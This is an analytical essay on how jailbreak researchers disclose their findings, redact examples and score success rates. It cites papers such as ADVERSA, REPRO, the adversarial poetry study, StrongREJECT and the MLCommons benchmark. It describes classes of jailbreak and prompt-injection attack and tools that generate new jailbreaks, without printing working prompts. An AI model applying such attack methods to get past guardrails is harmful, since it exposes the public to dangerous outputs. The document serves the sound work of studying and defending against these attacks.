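Chance is a poor explanation for the zero that Lent and colleagues found, shown in the bottom row. If 5 per cent of papers on language technology declared a report, a random sample of 80 would contain about four, and only about one such sample in sixty would contain none. The kind of model studied is a better explanation. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of machine-learning papers at the security conferences discussed ethics, and suggested that such work is often theoretical or done in a controlled environment. That would not excuse a paper about jailbreaking a chatbot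 that the public uses.

### Four declared choices from 2026

Recent jailbreak papers are often more explicit. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three leading commercial models in 15 conversations and got past the guardrails in four. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built software that searches for jailbreaks and tried it on 36 models from 11 families. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) covers open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba Cloud, among others, and *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

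The table includes only what the researchers declare. It illustrates the range of practice but is not a sample, so it can't show how common each choice is.

| Paper | Told developers before publishing? | Withheld | Released or offered | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | No | Successful prompts, and two of the five test objectives | Code, scores and logs; prompts to researchers on request | The class of attack was already known |
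| *REPRO* | No | The full collection of attacks found | Code, strategy library and seed prompts; attacks to affected developers on request | The test requests and techniques were already public |
| *TEMPLATEFUZZ* | Yes, with a three-month delay | Harmful outputs | An account of the general strategies | Developers needed time to fix the problem |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* | Yes, in April and May 2026 | The findings, "for now" | Reports to the three companies | Developers needed time to work on the problem |

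Alotaibi and Ahmed say that they did not notify developers and explain why, which no paper in the 2025 survey did. They also say they plan to notify developers in future if they find attack structures that nobody has reported before. A yes-or-no code for disclosure would still group them with researchers who never considered disclosure.

Both papers without advance notice withhold attacks but, oddly, release tools for generating more. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts but lists a model trained to write such prompts among the released tools. Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold their collection of attacks but publish the software that found them, and tell users they can generate their own collections. The software runs on a single consumer graphics card. Code that generates new jailbreaks is among the most usable things a paper can reveal, so withholding its past output protects very little.

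One argument for releasing such software is that companies can use it to test products before launch. Happe and Cito similarly argue that researchers should report specific flaws privately but publish general-purpose attack tools, as penetration testers have long done. This distinction is harder to maintain for jailbreaks, because releasing a tool that can produce a working prompt for almost any current model within minutes is close to publishing a set of specific flaws.

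*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes a public link to its artefact in the abstract. The section "Which examples are printed, and how are they redacted?" covers how authors edit the examples they print.

### Do the usual justifications hold up?

*ADVERSA* and *REPRO* both give "already known" as the reason for not telling developers. That reason needs more support than it usually gets, because a developer may know the general technique and every harmful request in a public benchmark without knowing that a particular prompt gets its model to answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed also report that their software frequently produced combinations that were not in its starting library. Under their own rule for future work, some of those combinations might have called for telling developers.

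Authors who report a large advance over earlier jailbreaks can't easily claim in their ethics statement that publication gives attackers no extra help. On a standard set of 100 requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed report success on every request for four models. The closest comparable earlier method had succeeded on between 0 and 71 per cent, and by that comparison the new software would help an attacker a great deal. The gain is modest compared with another earlier method, which needs more access to the model and had already reached 78 to 93 per cent. Neither gap is reliable, because Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the earlier figures from papers that used different judge models and query limits. To show that a jailbreak adds little, authors would have to run the best public alternative on the same model under the same conditions.

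Owiredu-Ashley's position has a different weakness. He withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that precise wording could help attackers. If so, the wording contains something that isn't already public, and the developers could have used it to test their guardrails. Telling the three companies involved would have taken only three messages. This argument is weaker against Alotaibi and Ahmed, who would have had to contact the makers of 11 model families, though they could have started with the largest.

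According to Lent and colleagues, researchers generally accept the need to "raise awareness" as a justification for attack papers. Authors who use this phrase should be able to say who is unaware, and of what. A private email would be enough to inform the developer, and a success rate and the product's name would usually be enough to inform the public. Authors who print a working prompt also need to argue that some group of defenders can't protect itself without the prompt and won't get it any other way.

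Authors can sometimes give evidence that attack examples can help defenders, rather than only saying that their work raises awareness. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. They found that existing detectors performed badly on a new variety of the attack, then trained a detector on examples they had generated. Attack success fell from 34.3 to 3.0 per cent, at a setting meant to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless documents. They warn that they have not hardened the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Most of the papers that Happe and Cito read only asserted a benefit to defenders. Nine gave helping defenders prepare as a reason for the work, but only three offered concrete advice on detection or remedies.

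Some authors argue instead that their system is too weak to do harm. Happe and Cito found this argument in about a fifth of the papers they reviewed, and noted one paper where it conflicted with the results. The researchers reported that models using their system fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly succeeded in 9, then wrote in the ethics section that the system's limited capabilities would limit the harm. The argument also won't hold for long, because somebody can connect the same code to a better model next year.

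A "for research only" notice has an effect only if somebody checks who the readers are. Happe and Cito note that sellers of commercial attack software often run background checks on buyers. Anyone can download the open-source equivalents. Owiredu-Ashley requires researchers to ask for the prompts and offers summaries of the two withheld objectives only to "verified AI safety researchers", but does not explain how the verification works. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their software as designed for defensive research but publish it under the MIT licence, which lets anybody use it for any purpose.

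## Which examples are printed, and how are they redacted?

A jailbreak example has three parts: the harmful request, the wording that gets it past the guardrails, and the model's response. Any of them can be dangerous. A universal jailbreak template is dangerous even if the request inside it is silly, and a correct recipe for a nerve agent remains dangerous after the prompt that produced it stops working. Authors therefore need to decide what makes each example risky before choosing how to redact it.

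### Tests for a single example

Researchers withhold some examples solely because of how severe the harm could be. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has the fullest written policy on how to judge this. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible, so they judged everything they might release by the worst realistic harm it could do rather than the harm they expected in a typical case. For each subject, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were.

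They also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. A printed response about making a weapon helps an attacker less than its subject suggests if the hard part is obtaining a controlled ingredient, but it may be all the attacker was missing if the hard part is knowing what to do.

Authors need to assess marginal uplift separately for the prompt and the response. They can compare the prompt with the best public jailbreak for the same model, and the response with what a library or search engine offers. Many responses that count as harmful contain nothing useful to an attacker. Maple and colleagues score most responses on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most subjects, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so a model can fail by endorsing a crime without explaining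 how to commit it. Printing that response without the prompt shows that a guardrail failed and gives an attacker nothing.

The number of models a jailbreak works on matters mainly when deciding whether to print the prompt. A template that works on one old model endangers few people, while one that works on twenty current models gives attackers a choice of targets and requires many companies to respond. Whether those companies can fix it matters too, for the reasons given in "Does publishing a jailbreak help defenders more than attackers?". Printing a template is easiest to justify if it worked on a single hosted model and failed when retested after a fix, and hardest if it still works on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

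Authors can often avoid the problem by using a milder case. To show that a guardrail fails, they can use any request the model normally refuses, even one whose answer could hardly hurt anyone. A mild example can't show that a model gives accurate help with weapons, however, because some developers use much stronger filters for weapons than for insults. Authors who print a mild example need other evidence for that more serious claim, such as scores from experts who read the full responses.

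### Outputs that are illegal to hold

In many countries, possessing or distributing sexual images of children is a crime whatever their value to research, and some countries extend the ban to generated images or written text. Maple and colleagues single out child sexual exploitation as the only category in their benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose. A toxicologist, by contrast, may have a good reason to read about a poison.

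If a response is illegal to possess, redacting it comes too late because the authors already have the original. Sending that original to a reviewer may be a further offence. Authors need legal advice before the experiment, covering every country where they work or store data. Depending on that advice, they might record only whether the model refused, or leave the test to an organisation that has permission to handle such material.

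Authors can still report how often the guardrails failed. Maple and colleagues found that, pooled across eight systems, 5.21 per cent of responses in this category were unsafe when the requests were plain and 14.78 per cent when jailbreaks disguised them. Child-safety experts told them that separate figures for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

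### What each kind of redaction preserves

Authors have six common ways to show a finding without printing the whole example, and they often combine several.

| Method | What readers still learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in request | What the prompt looks like | The model might have answered the harmless request anyway |
| Abridged transcript | That the model refused at first and then complied | The missing part may have been wrong or useless |
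| Placeholders for sensitive details | The structure and order of the response | A knowledgeable reader may fill the gaps |
| Described class without a prompt | Which kind of weakness exists | A precise description may be enough to rebuild the prompt |
| Aggregate scores | How often the jailbreak worked, and on what | Attackers learn where guardrails are weakest |
| Gated access | Everything, for approved readers | Poor vetting or a leak exposes the full material |

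Authors can print a stand-in request with either the real jailbreak template or an imitation of it. Printing the real template publishes the jailbreak, because readers can replace the stand-in with a harmful request. An imitation shows roughly what the prompts looked like but gives no evidence that they worked. A mild request that the model normally refuses is better evidence than a harmless one, because readers can see the change from refusal to compliance, but using one doesn't make the real template safe to print.

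Abridged transcripts are more informative if authors mark each cut, give its length and summarise an expert's assessment of the removed text. Without these details, a transcript that ends just as the instructions begin shows only that the model started to comply. The removed text might have been accurate, invented or copied from a school textbook.

Descriptions of a type of attack and its scores give readers nothing to paste into a chatbot, but they can still guide an attacker. Maple and colleagues published average rates of unsafe responses for broad categories of attack. Two categories drew unsafe responses about a third of the time, and four others only 12 to 15 per cent of the time. These averages are less useful to an attacker because they pool results across all the systems and so don't show which category works best on a particular model.

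All of these methods except gated access also make it harder for other researchers to check the result (see "What does withholding examples cost the evidence?").

### Placeholders in *Unvalidated Trust*

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, catalogued 41 recurring weaknesses in systems built around language models. He tested three commercial models and one he ran on his own equipment, and named all four so that others could repeat the work. Some responses looked like the beginnings of working code for spying on a computer's user or stealing data.

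Schwarz used neutral labels in place of sensitive details in such responses, like file paths, password locations and operating system commands. He left the logic and the order of steps intact so that readers could see how far the model had moved from discussing a harmful task to planning it.

Removing a detail works best when it is hard to find elsewhere, as an unusual reaction temperature might be. File paths and operating-system commands are usually in public manuals, so a competent programmer could restore many of them, and someone less competent could ask a language model to do it. The redacted example still contains a plan, which may be the part that a novice lacked.

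The placeholders also hide some of the evidence for Schwarz's scores. He counted a response as harmful only if it contained concrete elements such as named tools, commands or file paths. The placeholders replace many of these elements, so a reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether the response deserved its score.

Schwarz partly compensates with a second, restricted set of material. The public set contains his protocol, cleaned prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what he redacted. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which he shares in confidence with peer reviewers and the affected companies, but other researchers have no automatic right to it.

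Schwarz also offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive. This is usually a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. If he hands over the archive a year later and its hash matches, the recipient knows that he hasn't altered it since. The match doesn't show that he ran the experiments properly.

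### The verse-form prompts

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 20 handwritten prompts in verse on 25 models and reported an average attack success rate of 62 per cent. They printed none of the prompts, writing that they would leave out operational details to maintain safety. Instead they printed a "sanitized structural proxy", a short poem about baking a cake, which can prove little about the prompts it replaces.

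DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that the researchers withheld specific examples for security reasons. According to Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, one of the researchers, Matteo Prandi, told The Verge that the prompts were too dangerous for the public. He also said they were something "almost everybody can do".

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If almost everybody can write such prompts, printing one gives attackers little that they couldn't produce themselves once they know the class, which the paper's title names. Withholding makes more sense if the 20 handwritten prompts were unusually good. Some evidence suggests they were, because prompts that a language model converted into verse succeeded only about 43 per cent of the time. Printing the handwritten set might therefore have saved attackers some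 trial and error.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, disagreed with the decision to withhold the prompts on security grounds. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on Schneier on Security, he wrote that the researchers should release their data. He gave no detailed argument, but there are reasons to release it. No model would refuse the request in the cake poem, so the poem can't show a guardrail failing. The abstract also reports that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, while the introduction gives up to three times. The two figures may describe different breakdowns, but readers can't recompute either without the data.

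Schneier's remedy goes further than necessary. Eight of the 20 prompts concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and the case for publishing those is weak. But Bisconti and colleagues could have printed one of the three prompts about manipulation, or a new prompt with a mild request that models normally refuse, and given the rest to independent reviewers. One real example would probably have added little risk, and it would have been much better evidence than the cake example.

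### The MLCommons policy

Maple and colleagues had a harder problem because their benchmark ranks products publicly and must stay useful for the next round of tests. They applied 12 jailbreaks to 264 requests, 24 on each of 11 subjects, and tested the plain and disguised versions on eight systems. The results omit one jailbreak because the automated scoring couldn't handle it. Across the other 11, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent for disguised ones.

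They divided the material as follows.

| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | An overall grade for each system; rates by subject and by attack category, pooled across systems | Each system's rates by subject and by attack category |
| Attacks | The broad categories | The specific attacks, their settings and their code |
| Prompts | How the researchers selected the requests | The disguised prompts, and which attack went with which request |
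| Scoring | The rubric, the stages and the measured error rates | The judge models, their instructions and the thresholds |

All eight systems are open-weight, and Maple and colleagues name every one: Gemma 3N E4B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba Cloud, LFM2-24B-A2B from Liquid AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, and MiniMax M2.7. For version 0.5, MLCommons had anonymised the results as well as withholding the attacks. The developers of the eight systems had 14 days' notice and could refuse publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none of the eight licences did.

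Maple and colleagues withheld their attacks, although all of them came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The full collection would give an attacker a tested shortlist, because the researchers tried different settings for each attack and kept those with the highest success rates. Without that testing, a list of attacks that are already public should be fairly safe by the test of marginal uplift.

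Their other reason is that if the prompts were public, developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts, and the models would score better without being safer. So they want developers to learn in general terms how a model failed, but not to receive the test prompts. This protects the benchmark but makes the failures somewhat harder to fix. Schwarz, by contrast, offers affected companies the full transcripts, and the rapid-response filter that Peng and colleagues built needs at least one real example to learn from.

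The strictest limits apply to results on individual systems. For weapons of mass destruction, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. For child sexual exploitation, they hope to publish each system's rate in future, following the experts' advice, but only with a margin of error. A member organisation proposed including the margin of error, arguing that such sensitive results must be accurate.

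The present benchmark can't meet the condition for any subject. When the researchers checked the automated scoring against human labels, they found that it had passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. With only 24 plain requests per subject, a single misjudged response also moves a system's baseline rate by about four percentage points. A company could be accused of producing child-abuse material because of a scoring error. Researchers who write ordinary jailbreak papers seldom consider this reason for withholding a number, but it also applies when they rely on a judge model they haven't checked.

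Before publication, MLCommons circulated the preliminary results and the proposed disclosure rules to members of its working group and to outside experts. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the rules for their field. MLCommons also contributed to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on testing AI systems, and received comments from others working on the standard.

Such consultation brings in knowledge that a small team lacks, but it also gives companies a say in what the public learns about their own industry. The researchers include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight systems are Google's. As a safeguard, authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, these checks have included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member. A review by someone with no ties to MLCommons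 would be more convincing.

### Two precedents from outside AI

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

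The plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board considered revised manuscripts and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

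Authors who promise gated access to jailbreak prompts need to decide who will check applicants, and how, before they submit the paper. Otherwise they may never set up the process they describe in the ethics statement.

The second case concerned car theft. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, by the computer scientists Verdult, Garcia and Ege, described weaknesses in a chip meant to stop a car from starting without its own key. The USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for August 2013. Volkswagen, which used the chip, went to court in England to stop publication. Mr Justice Birss granted a preliminary injunction on 25 June 2013, according to *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013), a post on The IPKat, an intellectual-property law blog. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that he recognised the high value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions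 of cars.

The injunction covered key sections of the paper and, according to USENIX, bound the authors, their institutions and anyone who helped them publish. The authors withdrew the paper. Verdult still spoke at the conference, but only about the background to the work. The authors also published a hash of the final manuscript so they could later prove what they had written before the ban.

The paper appeared in 2015, after two years of suppression. According to the security company Bitdefender, Verdult said the published version left out only one sentence, which described one component of the chip's calculations. The published text still can't match the hash, because a hash covers every character. Anyone who wants to check the authors' claim needs the original file.

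The injunction looks weak when judged by the tests used for jailbreak examples. On marginal uplift, Bitdefender reports the researchers' claim that the program they worked from had been online since 2009. On patching, The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* argued that no simple update could replace the chip's faulty cryptography, and that the injunction hadn't made any car safer. The argument on the judge's side is that the injunction would have delayed thieves who couldn't work out the attack themselves.

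Accounts differ on how much warning the companies had. SOLV, a Dutch law firm, quotes a statement in the published paper that the researchers notified the manufacturer in November 2012, while The Conversation gives May 2012. Bitdefender reports that the Swiss maker of the chip was told in 2012, but Volkswagen only in May 2013. If Bitdefender is right, Volkswagen, which had the most to lose, had about a month before the hearing, which left little time to negotiate over a sentence. Volkswagen asked a court to block whole sections.

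### One finding, from the tests to the page

In this invented example, four researchers find a template that works on three hosted chatbots and one open-weight model. It succeeds in 58 of 100 attempts, compared with 6 of 100 for the best public template on the same models. Their most striking transcript contains instructions for making a toxic gas. They report everything privately, and 60 days later two of the three companies have fixed the problem.

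The researchers print none of the gas transcript because the potential harm is too severe. Placeholders wouldn't make it safe to print, since the order of the steps might help a reader who already knows some chemistry. Even an abridged version would give readers little information beyond a score.

The template fails the other tests because it works far better than anything public, one company hasn't responded, and nobody can fix the downloaded copies of the open-weight model. So the researchers name its general class and leave out the wording.

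They then look for a milder case and find that all four models refuse to write fake restaurant reviews. This is enough to show the guardrails failing, but it doesn't show that the template works for chemistry. For that they ask two chemists to assess the responses, and they report the results as numbers. The printed example reads:

> We asked for a five-star review of a restaurant that does not exist. The model refused. When we put the same request in our template (210 words, withheld), it wrote a 94-word review beginning "We came for the soup and stayed for the pudding." We also used the template for 40 requests about toxic chemicals. The model answered 22, and two chemists judged 9 of those answers accurate enough to help someone cause harm. We gave the full transcripts to the affected developers and to an independent reviewer.

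A sceptical reader still has to trust the researchers about the template and the chemistry, but knows exactly what they withheld and who has seen it. If all four models had been hosted and the template had failed in all 100 attempts after the fixes, the researchers could reasonably have printed it after also testing some reworded versions.

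## What does withholding examples cost the evidence?

Other researchers can check a published success rate by rerunning the jailbreak to see whether they get a similar figure, or by reading the original responses to see whether they agree with the scores. Rerunning requires the jailbreak itself, which is often the most dangerous thing the authors have, but rescoring requires only the requests and responses, many of which are harmless or useless. Authors who withhold everything for safety prevent both checks, even when they have a good reason to prevent only one.

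### What a reader needs

| Detail | Why a reader needs it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The list of requests | Some may be repetitive, unanswerable or not really forbidden | Little, for most subjects |
| The exact model version, its settings and the test date | Developers change hosted models | Little beyond the product's name |
| The number of attempts per request | More attempts produce more successes | An idea of how much persistence it takes |
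| The scoring rule and the judge model's instructions | Two rules can give very different rates for the same responses | A way to score their own attempts |
| A random sample of responses | Readers can see what counted as a success | Depends on the subject |
| The jailbreak prompt | Nobody can rerun the exact test without it | The jailbreak |

A jailbreak's high success rate is weak evidence if the test requests were poorly chosen. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in one popular collection asked for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that subject could count 24 times. Another collection included a question about cannabis that GPT-4 answered without any jailbreak.

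If a paper reports a success rate of 60 per cent and another team gets 5 per cent six months later, the developer may have fixed the flaw, or the original figure may have been wrong. Nobody can begin to work out which without knowing the version tested and the date. Hiding the product's name makes this even harder (see "Should papers name the commercial models they tested?").

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts can affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A jailbreak with a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

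They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta, without a jailbreak. With one attempt per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their scoring methods. With 100 attempts per request, it was 50, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the method. Authors need to give the jailbreak and the plain request the same number of attempts, or they will credit the jailbreak with the effect of asking repeatedly.

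Researchers also need to say whether their success rate counts requests or responses. If each of 50 requests draws one harmful response in 100 attempts, the success rate is 100 per cent by request but 1 per cent by response. Researchers who withhold their prompts can still print these details, which would help an attacker very little.

### How a judge model's errors add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers collect 2,000 responses, of which 5 per cent are truly harmful. The judge model flags 95 per cent of the harmful responses but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

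| | Truly harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model flags it | 95 | 190 | 285 |
| Judge model passes it | 5 | 1,710 | 1,715 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The paper reports a success rate of 285 in 2,000, or 14.25 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Two thirds of the reported successes are harmless responses that the judge model misclassified as harmful. The model classifies 90 per cent of the responses correctly, but there are so many more harmless responses than harmful ones that its errors on a small share of them outnumber the real successes. Without transcripts, readers cannot tell that the reported rate is inflated.

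False successes make up a smaller share of the reported successes when a jailbreak works often. If half the responses were truly harmful, the same judge model would label 52.5 per cent as harmful, and fewer than one in ten of those labels would be wrong. False successes are therefore most misleading when guardrails usually hold. Some of the strongest guardrails block help with weapons, and this is also where authors have the best reasons to withhold transcripts.

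Authors can help readers correct the reported rate by publishing the judge model's error rates. The reader subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. With a reported rate of 14.25 per cent, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent, the true rate is (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5 per cent. The result is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the judge model really flags 12 per cent of harmless responses, the same reported rate corresponds to a true rate of 2.7 per cent, and if it flags 8 per cent, to 7.2 per cent.

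It would be better for people to read all 285 flagged responses. They would keep 95 as harmful and report a rate of 4.75 per cent, which is very close to the true rate. They could also check a random sample of the other 1,715 for harmful responses that the judge model missed. Researchers could do this without publishing any transcripts.

If researchers publish some examples, how they choose them matters more than how many they print. Five drawn at random from the 285 claimed successes would almost certainly include at least one that isn't genuine, since all five would be genuine only about once in 260 draws. Fifty that the researchers picked themselves might all be genuine, because they have 95 genuine ones to choose from.

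### The StrongREJECT study

The best-known investigation of exaggerated success rates began with a failed replication. Yong and colleagues (2023) had reported that a jailbreak using translation succeeded 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4. As an example, they printed only the opening of one alarming reply about explosives. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), the same team as Souly and colleagues, describe their attempt to replicate the result. The first few sentences of the reply looked like a success, but the rest was too vague to help anyone build anything.

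Souly and colleagues printed three complete replies to the same request, and none contained usable information. The replies show that the printed excerpt was poor evidence for the success rate, because a useless answer can start the same way as a dangerous one. Three replies to one request can't refute the rate itself, which was measured over a whole set of requests.

To test the scoring methods, the team then collected 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks from four models and paid five people to rate each response, stopping when the $2,500 budget ran out. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), the crudest method, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored responses 0.484 too high on average. It also ranked the jailbreaks badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the jailbreaks it placed near the top tended to be the ones people rated lower. Most other existing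 methods also scored too high, but one moderation tool scored too low.

The team built the StrongREJECT benchmark in response. Its scorer gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the response is. The scores were only 0.012 too high on average. The team used the benchmark to test 37 published jailbreaks on three models with 313 requests. A few were highly effective, but most scored well below the claims in their original papers. Bowen and colleagues report that many with claimed success rates near 100 per cent scored below 0.2. This was partly because jailbreaks tended to make the answers worse, at least with the models of the time.

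The comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier papers. A StrongREJECT score measures the average quality of the answers, while a success rate is the share of answers that pass some threshold. A jailbreak that always draws a half-useful answer would score 0.5 on StrongREJECT and 100 per cent under a rule that counts every non-refusal as a success. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "100 per cent" and no responses will probably imagine much more harmful answers.

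### What later work on scoring found

Two years later, results still depended heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, and one kind again used translation. It succeeded on 96 per cent of requests when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7 per cent when they used a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent when they used a judge model with StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

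Stricter-looking methods don't always give lower figures. For another jailbreak, the trained classifier found no successes, while the judge model found successes in 37.3 per cent of cases. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked the judge model against human labels in this setting, so they can't say which method was wrong. They could at least read the disputed responses, whereas readers of a paper that withholds every response have only the percentages.

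*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common scoring methods with human labels on two sets of responses. The best method, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of the unsuccessful responses in one set and 3.9 per cent in the other as successes. StrongREJECT came second on both. Even a false-positive rate of 3.9 per cent would make more than two in five reported successes wrong in the invented example above. MLCommons' scoring, which wrongly flagged more than a third of safe responses, would make a far larger share wrong.

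A judge model can also arrive at roughly the right success rate while getting many individual responses wrong. Mu tested the scorer from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, on 330 responses, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published accuracy and precision imply that the scorer flagged about 85 responses as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly offset each other, so the scorer's success rate was 26 per cent, compared with 22 per cent from the human labels. Comparing only those two rates would not reveal that about a third of the responses it flagged were wrong.

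Agreement figures can also make a judge model look more reliable than it is. In *MultiBreak* (2026), one judge model agreed with people on about 77 per cent of the responses from a DeepSeek model. After correcting for chance agreement, its score was only 0.145, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two other judge models gave success rates about 30 per cent apart for the same target models.

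The human labels are imperfect too. Mu notes that the people who labelled one of the sets sometimes disagreed, so some apparent errors by a scoring method may be the labellers' errors. Each set also came from a team that had developed one of the six methods, and one of those teams had developed JADES. This possible bias is less worrying because JADES also came first on the other team's set.

For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), people labelled a sample of responses without seeing which model had written them or what the judge model had decided. The judge model agreed with their consensus on 92 of 97 responses and wrongly counted the other five as successes. Even a small check like this can show readers the size and direction of the judge model's error, and researchers can report it without printing any of the responses.

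Publishing code doesn't by itself make the evidence reliable. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list 34 attack methods, 28 of which have public code. But they found that evaluations often lacked reproducible protocols, and warned that an attack with a high success rate may not reproduce consistently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support claims that one attack is stronger, or one system safer, than another. Attackers can run the code even if the evaluation was unsound, so releasing it can create most of the risk of openness without much of the scientific benefit.

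### Does the field need more examples?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on the ICLR machine-learning conference's blog, Javier Rando argues that many jailbreak papers add very little knowledge. He compares them to the competition for higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, because researchers seek slightly higher success rates without learning much about why guardrails fail. He wants authors to ask whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one.

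Rando cites the buffer overflow as a precedent. This is a software flaw that lets an attacker write data where a program shouldn't allow it. He writes that researchers didn't follow the original paper with hundreds more on slight variations, and that the valuable work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or defended against it. He also points out that people who test models' robustness still use one of the original automated jailbreaks instead of its marginally better successors. He would welcome papers that break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or that examine new kinds of system.

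If Rando is right, the case for printing prompts from an incremental paper is very weak. A method that raises a known jailbreak's success rate by five percentage points gives attackers a slightly better tool but teaches readers almost nothing new. The difference may not even be real, since scoring rules and the number of attempts can change results so much.

Rando reports several replies to his argument. Some colleagues told him that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, though he would rather they worked on more promising problems. Others said that authors are bad judges of their own papers' importance and that reviewers should help judge it.

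A better reply is that somebody should test a developer's claim to have fixed a jailbreak, even if the resulting paper is dull. Rando sees little value in showing that a small change to a jailbreak gets past a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But how small a change is enough varies, and it matters to customers. For instance, the rapid-response filters that Peng and colleagues built blocked most modified versions too.

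That reply justifies doing the work but not printing the prompts. Readers need to know how many variations the researchers tried, how they chose them and how many succeeded. The researchers can send the variations to the developer privately. After the first example or two of a new class, further prompts mostly help people who want to use them. Readers would learn more from a random sample of responses, including failures.

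### Jailbreaks that outsiders cannot see

Researchers at the companies that make the models can test jailbreaks that nobody else has. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, used 28 jailbreaks to study Anthropic's Claude models. All four list Anthropic as their affiliation. Fifteen jailbreaks came from the company's bug bounty, five from government safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and only eight from published work.

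The private collection improved the study in one respect, because most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking guardrails in use, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. An outsider who has only published jailbreaks to test with may conclude that a guardrail is strong because it stops all of them.

Outsiders can't fully check the results. Zhu and colleagues describe each jailbreak briefly and omit the full templates to avoid misuse, so another team could repeat the tests with the eight public jailbreaks but couldn't reproduce an average over all 28. They do report results for individual jailbreaks. If another team got similar figures for the public eight, readers would have some reason to trust the testing procedure, though not the figures for the other 20.

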